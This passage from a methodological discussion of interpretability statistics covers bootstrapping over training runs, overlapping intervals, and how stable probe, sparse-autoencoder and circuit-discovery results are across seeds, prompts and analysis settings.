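Publishing the ten run averages for each feature type and layer would settle this without new training. The difference in loss between normal and myopic models doesn't have the same problem, because each run contributes only one loss. That difference is also much larger than the reported spreads.

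### Resampling whole runs

The bootstrap can also resample whole runs instead of individual pairs. We draw ten times, with replacement, from the ten runs, keeping each run's tags, positions and layers together. We then compute the layer's mean from the drawn runs, repeat this 10,000 times and read off the interval as before.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed a version that resamples training runs as well as test examples. They trained BERT from 25 random seeds and compared two ways of reducing gender bias, both of which used text with swapped pronouns. The p-value for the difference between the two was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the test examples, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Resampling only the seeds would therefore have led them to report a difference the data don't establish. Applying this method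 to the story model would mean resampling texts as well as runs.

Ten runs are few even for this method. If the run averages follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval from ten of them will contain the true mean only about 90% of the time. Simulations in *Learning Gaussian graphical models from correlated data* show a similar problem. Resampling whole families produced about 1.5 times the intended rate of false positives with 40 families, though in simple cases the rate was correct with 120 or more. An interval based on the $t$ distribution, which allows for small samples, would be wider and so more likely to contain the true mean.

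### Overlapping intervals

Two layers can differ consistently even when their intervals overlap. Suppose ten runs have layer 2 averages equal to the whole numbers from 2 to 11, and the layer 3 average is 0.8 higher in five of the runs and 1.2 higher in the other five. The interval is about 4.7 to 8.3 for layer 2 and 5.7 to 9.3 for layer 3, so the two overlap heavily even though layer 3 is higher in every run. If we take the difference within each run and bootstrap those differences, the interval is 0.88 to 1.12, which is well above zero. The two wide intervals mostly reflect differences between runs, which cancel when we compare two layers of the same model.

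Sellam and colleagues found such a case in real models. Across seeds, the models' bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before further training on text with swapped pronouns and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. The ranges overlap, but the average change within a seed was −0.162 (p = 0.001).

Comparing layers of the story model also requires a common scale, because each layer has its own probes and raw influence depends on the size of their weights. One such scale is the share of pairs in which direct influence is larger. One could compute this share for each run and bootstrap the difference between layers. Until someone does, small differences in the test results, such as 64% at layer 2 and 62% at layer 3 for part of speech, are not evidence that the layers differ.

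### Stability across training seeds

No other study has measured how much influences vary between training runs, but there is good evidence on how much probe scores vary. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. Probe scores for part of speech and dependency followed similar paths in all the runs of a given size, even though the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. However, the probes used a weighted mixture of all the layers, so the result doesn't show that the profile across layers is equally stable.

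In two of the 50 runs, both of the largest size, the loss spiked during training and accuracy ended up well below that of the others. With only ten runs, one such outlier can push the p-value of a signed-rank test above the corrected threshold, so it helps to see each run's results, not just the mean.

The features of a sparse autoencoder also depend on the seed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an autoencoder with just 15 features, retrained from five seeds. On average, 93.3% of the features in one version had a close match in another. The paper contrasts this with the figure of about 30% that earlier work reported for large autoencoders. The autoencoder behind the Q values for Gemma has 16,384 features, so another seed might well have produced a different list of extreme cases.

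### Stability across data and settings

Most research on the stability of attribution concerns circuits, which describe causal effects in a finished model rather than influences during training. The usual measure of stability is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

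Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the variation to individual connections. They measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A circuit includes only connections that score highly enough, so small changes in the average scores can move many connections in or out.

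They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The average Jaccard index across three tasks and three models was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. New prompts from the same source gave an average of 0.790 and paraphrased prompts 0.799, but the paraphrases didn't cover the subject–verb agreement task, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

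Changing the settings had even larger effects. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers compared seven configurations with the median circuit for each task. The index fell as low as 0.086 on a task about predicting years, but never below 0.53 on subject–verb agreement, the only grammatical task. Although the agreement circuits were relatively stable, they described the model badly, giving a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts.

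Some of this variation comes from imperfect estimates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved on integrated gradients by weighting the slope at each step of the path by how far the component's activation moves in that step. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 2, and then stays at 1 while the slope is 0. The true effect is 2. Integrated gradients multiplies the total movement by the average slope, which gives 1, while the new method gives 2. The new method's circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from integrated gradients, and often more so.

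Even with better estimates, the results depended on wording. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over templates may therefore describe a mixture of mechanisms that the model never uses together. The story-model influences are also averages over many kinds of sentence, so they could hide similar differences.

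Some circuits are stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0 across three seeds and different subsets of the data for circuits that represent whether something is alive. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two resamples of the data for Gemma 2 2B gave circuits with indices of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the average directions computed from those circuits had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. Two resamples are very few, but the result makes sense because swapping a few features in a circuit hardly changes their average. Directions for broad categories may be more reproducible than lists of components.

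In the largest test of settings, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small, using the task about Mary and John. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The circuits pointed mainly to early layers in 47.9% of cases, to late layers in 43.6% and to middle layers in 8.5%. Two circuits chosen at random typically shared only 4% of their connections.

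Much of the disagreement about layers is associated with circuit size, as large circuits tended to indicate early layers and small ones late layers. But even among circuits of the same size, two combinations of settings gave different layers 27% of the time. The rate for random circuits was 38%, so the method detects some signal, but not enough to make a claim about layers independent of the settings. The exact percentages depend on which combinations produced a circuit. One of the four evaluation metrics accounted for 52% of those combinations, because the rule for choosing a circuit rejected most results from the other three. The study also covers only one model and one task.

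To get an interval, Mahale resampled the combinations of settings rather than the pairs, for the same reason that we should resample training runs. Changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference. For a description that used both layer and circuit size, two combinations of settings disagreed 73.2% of the time overall and 73.1% when they used the same prompt sample. Using the same evaluation metric lowered the disagreement to 59.4%. If the story-model influences behave similarly, more seeds would narrow the intervals without reducing the main source of uncertainty. A more useful check would be to recompute the influences in the existing runs with another type of probe, or with gradients averaged over each training step, and see whether the order of direct and pre-cached influence at each layer stays the same.
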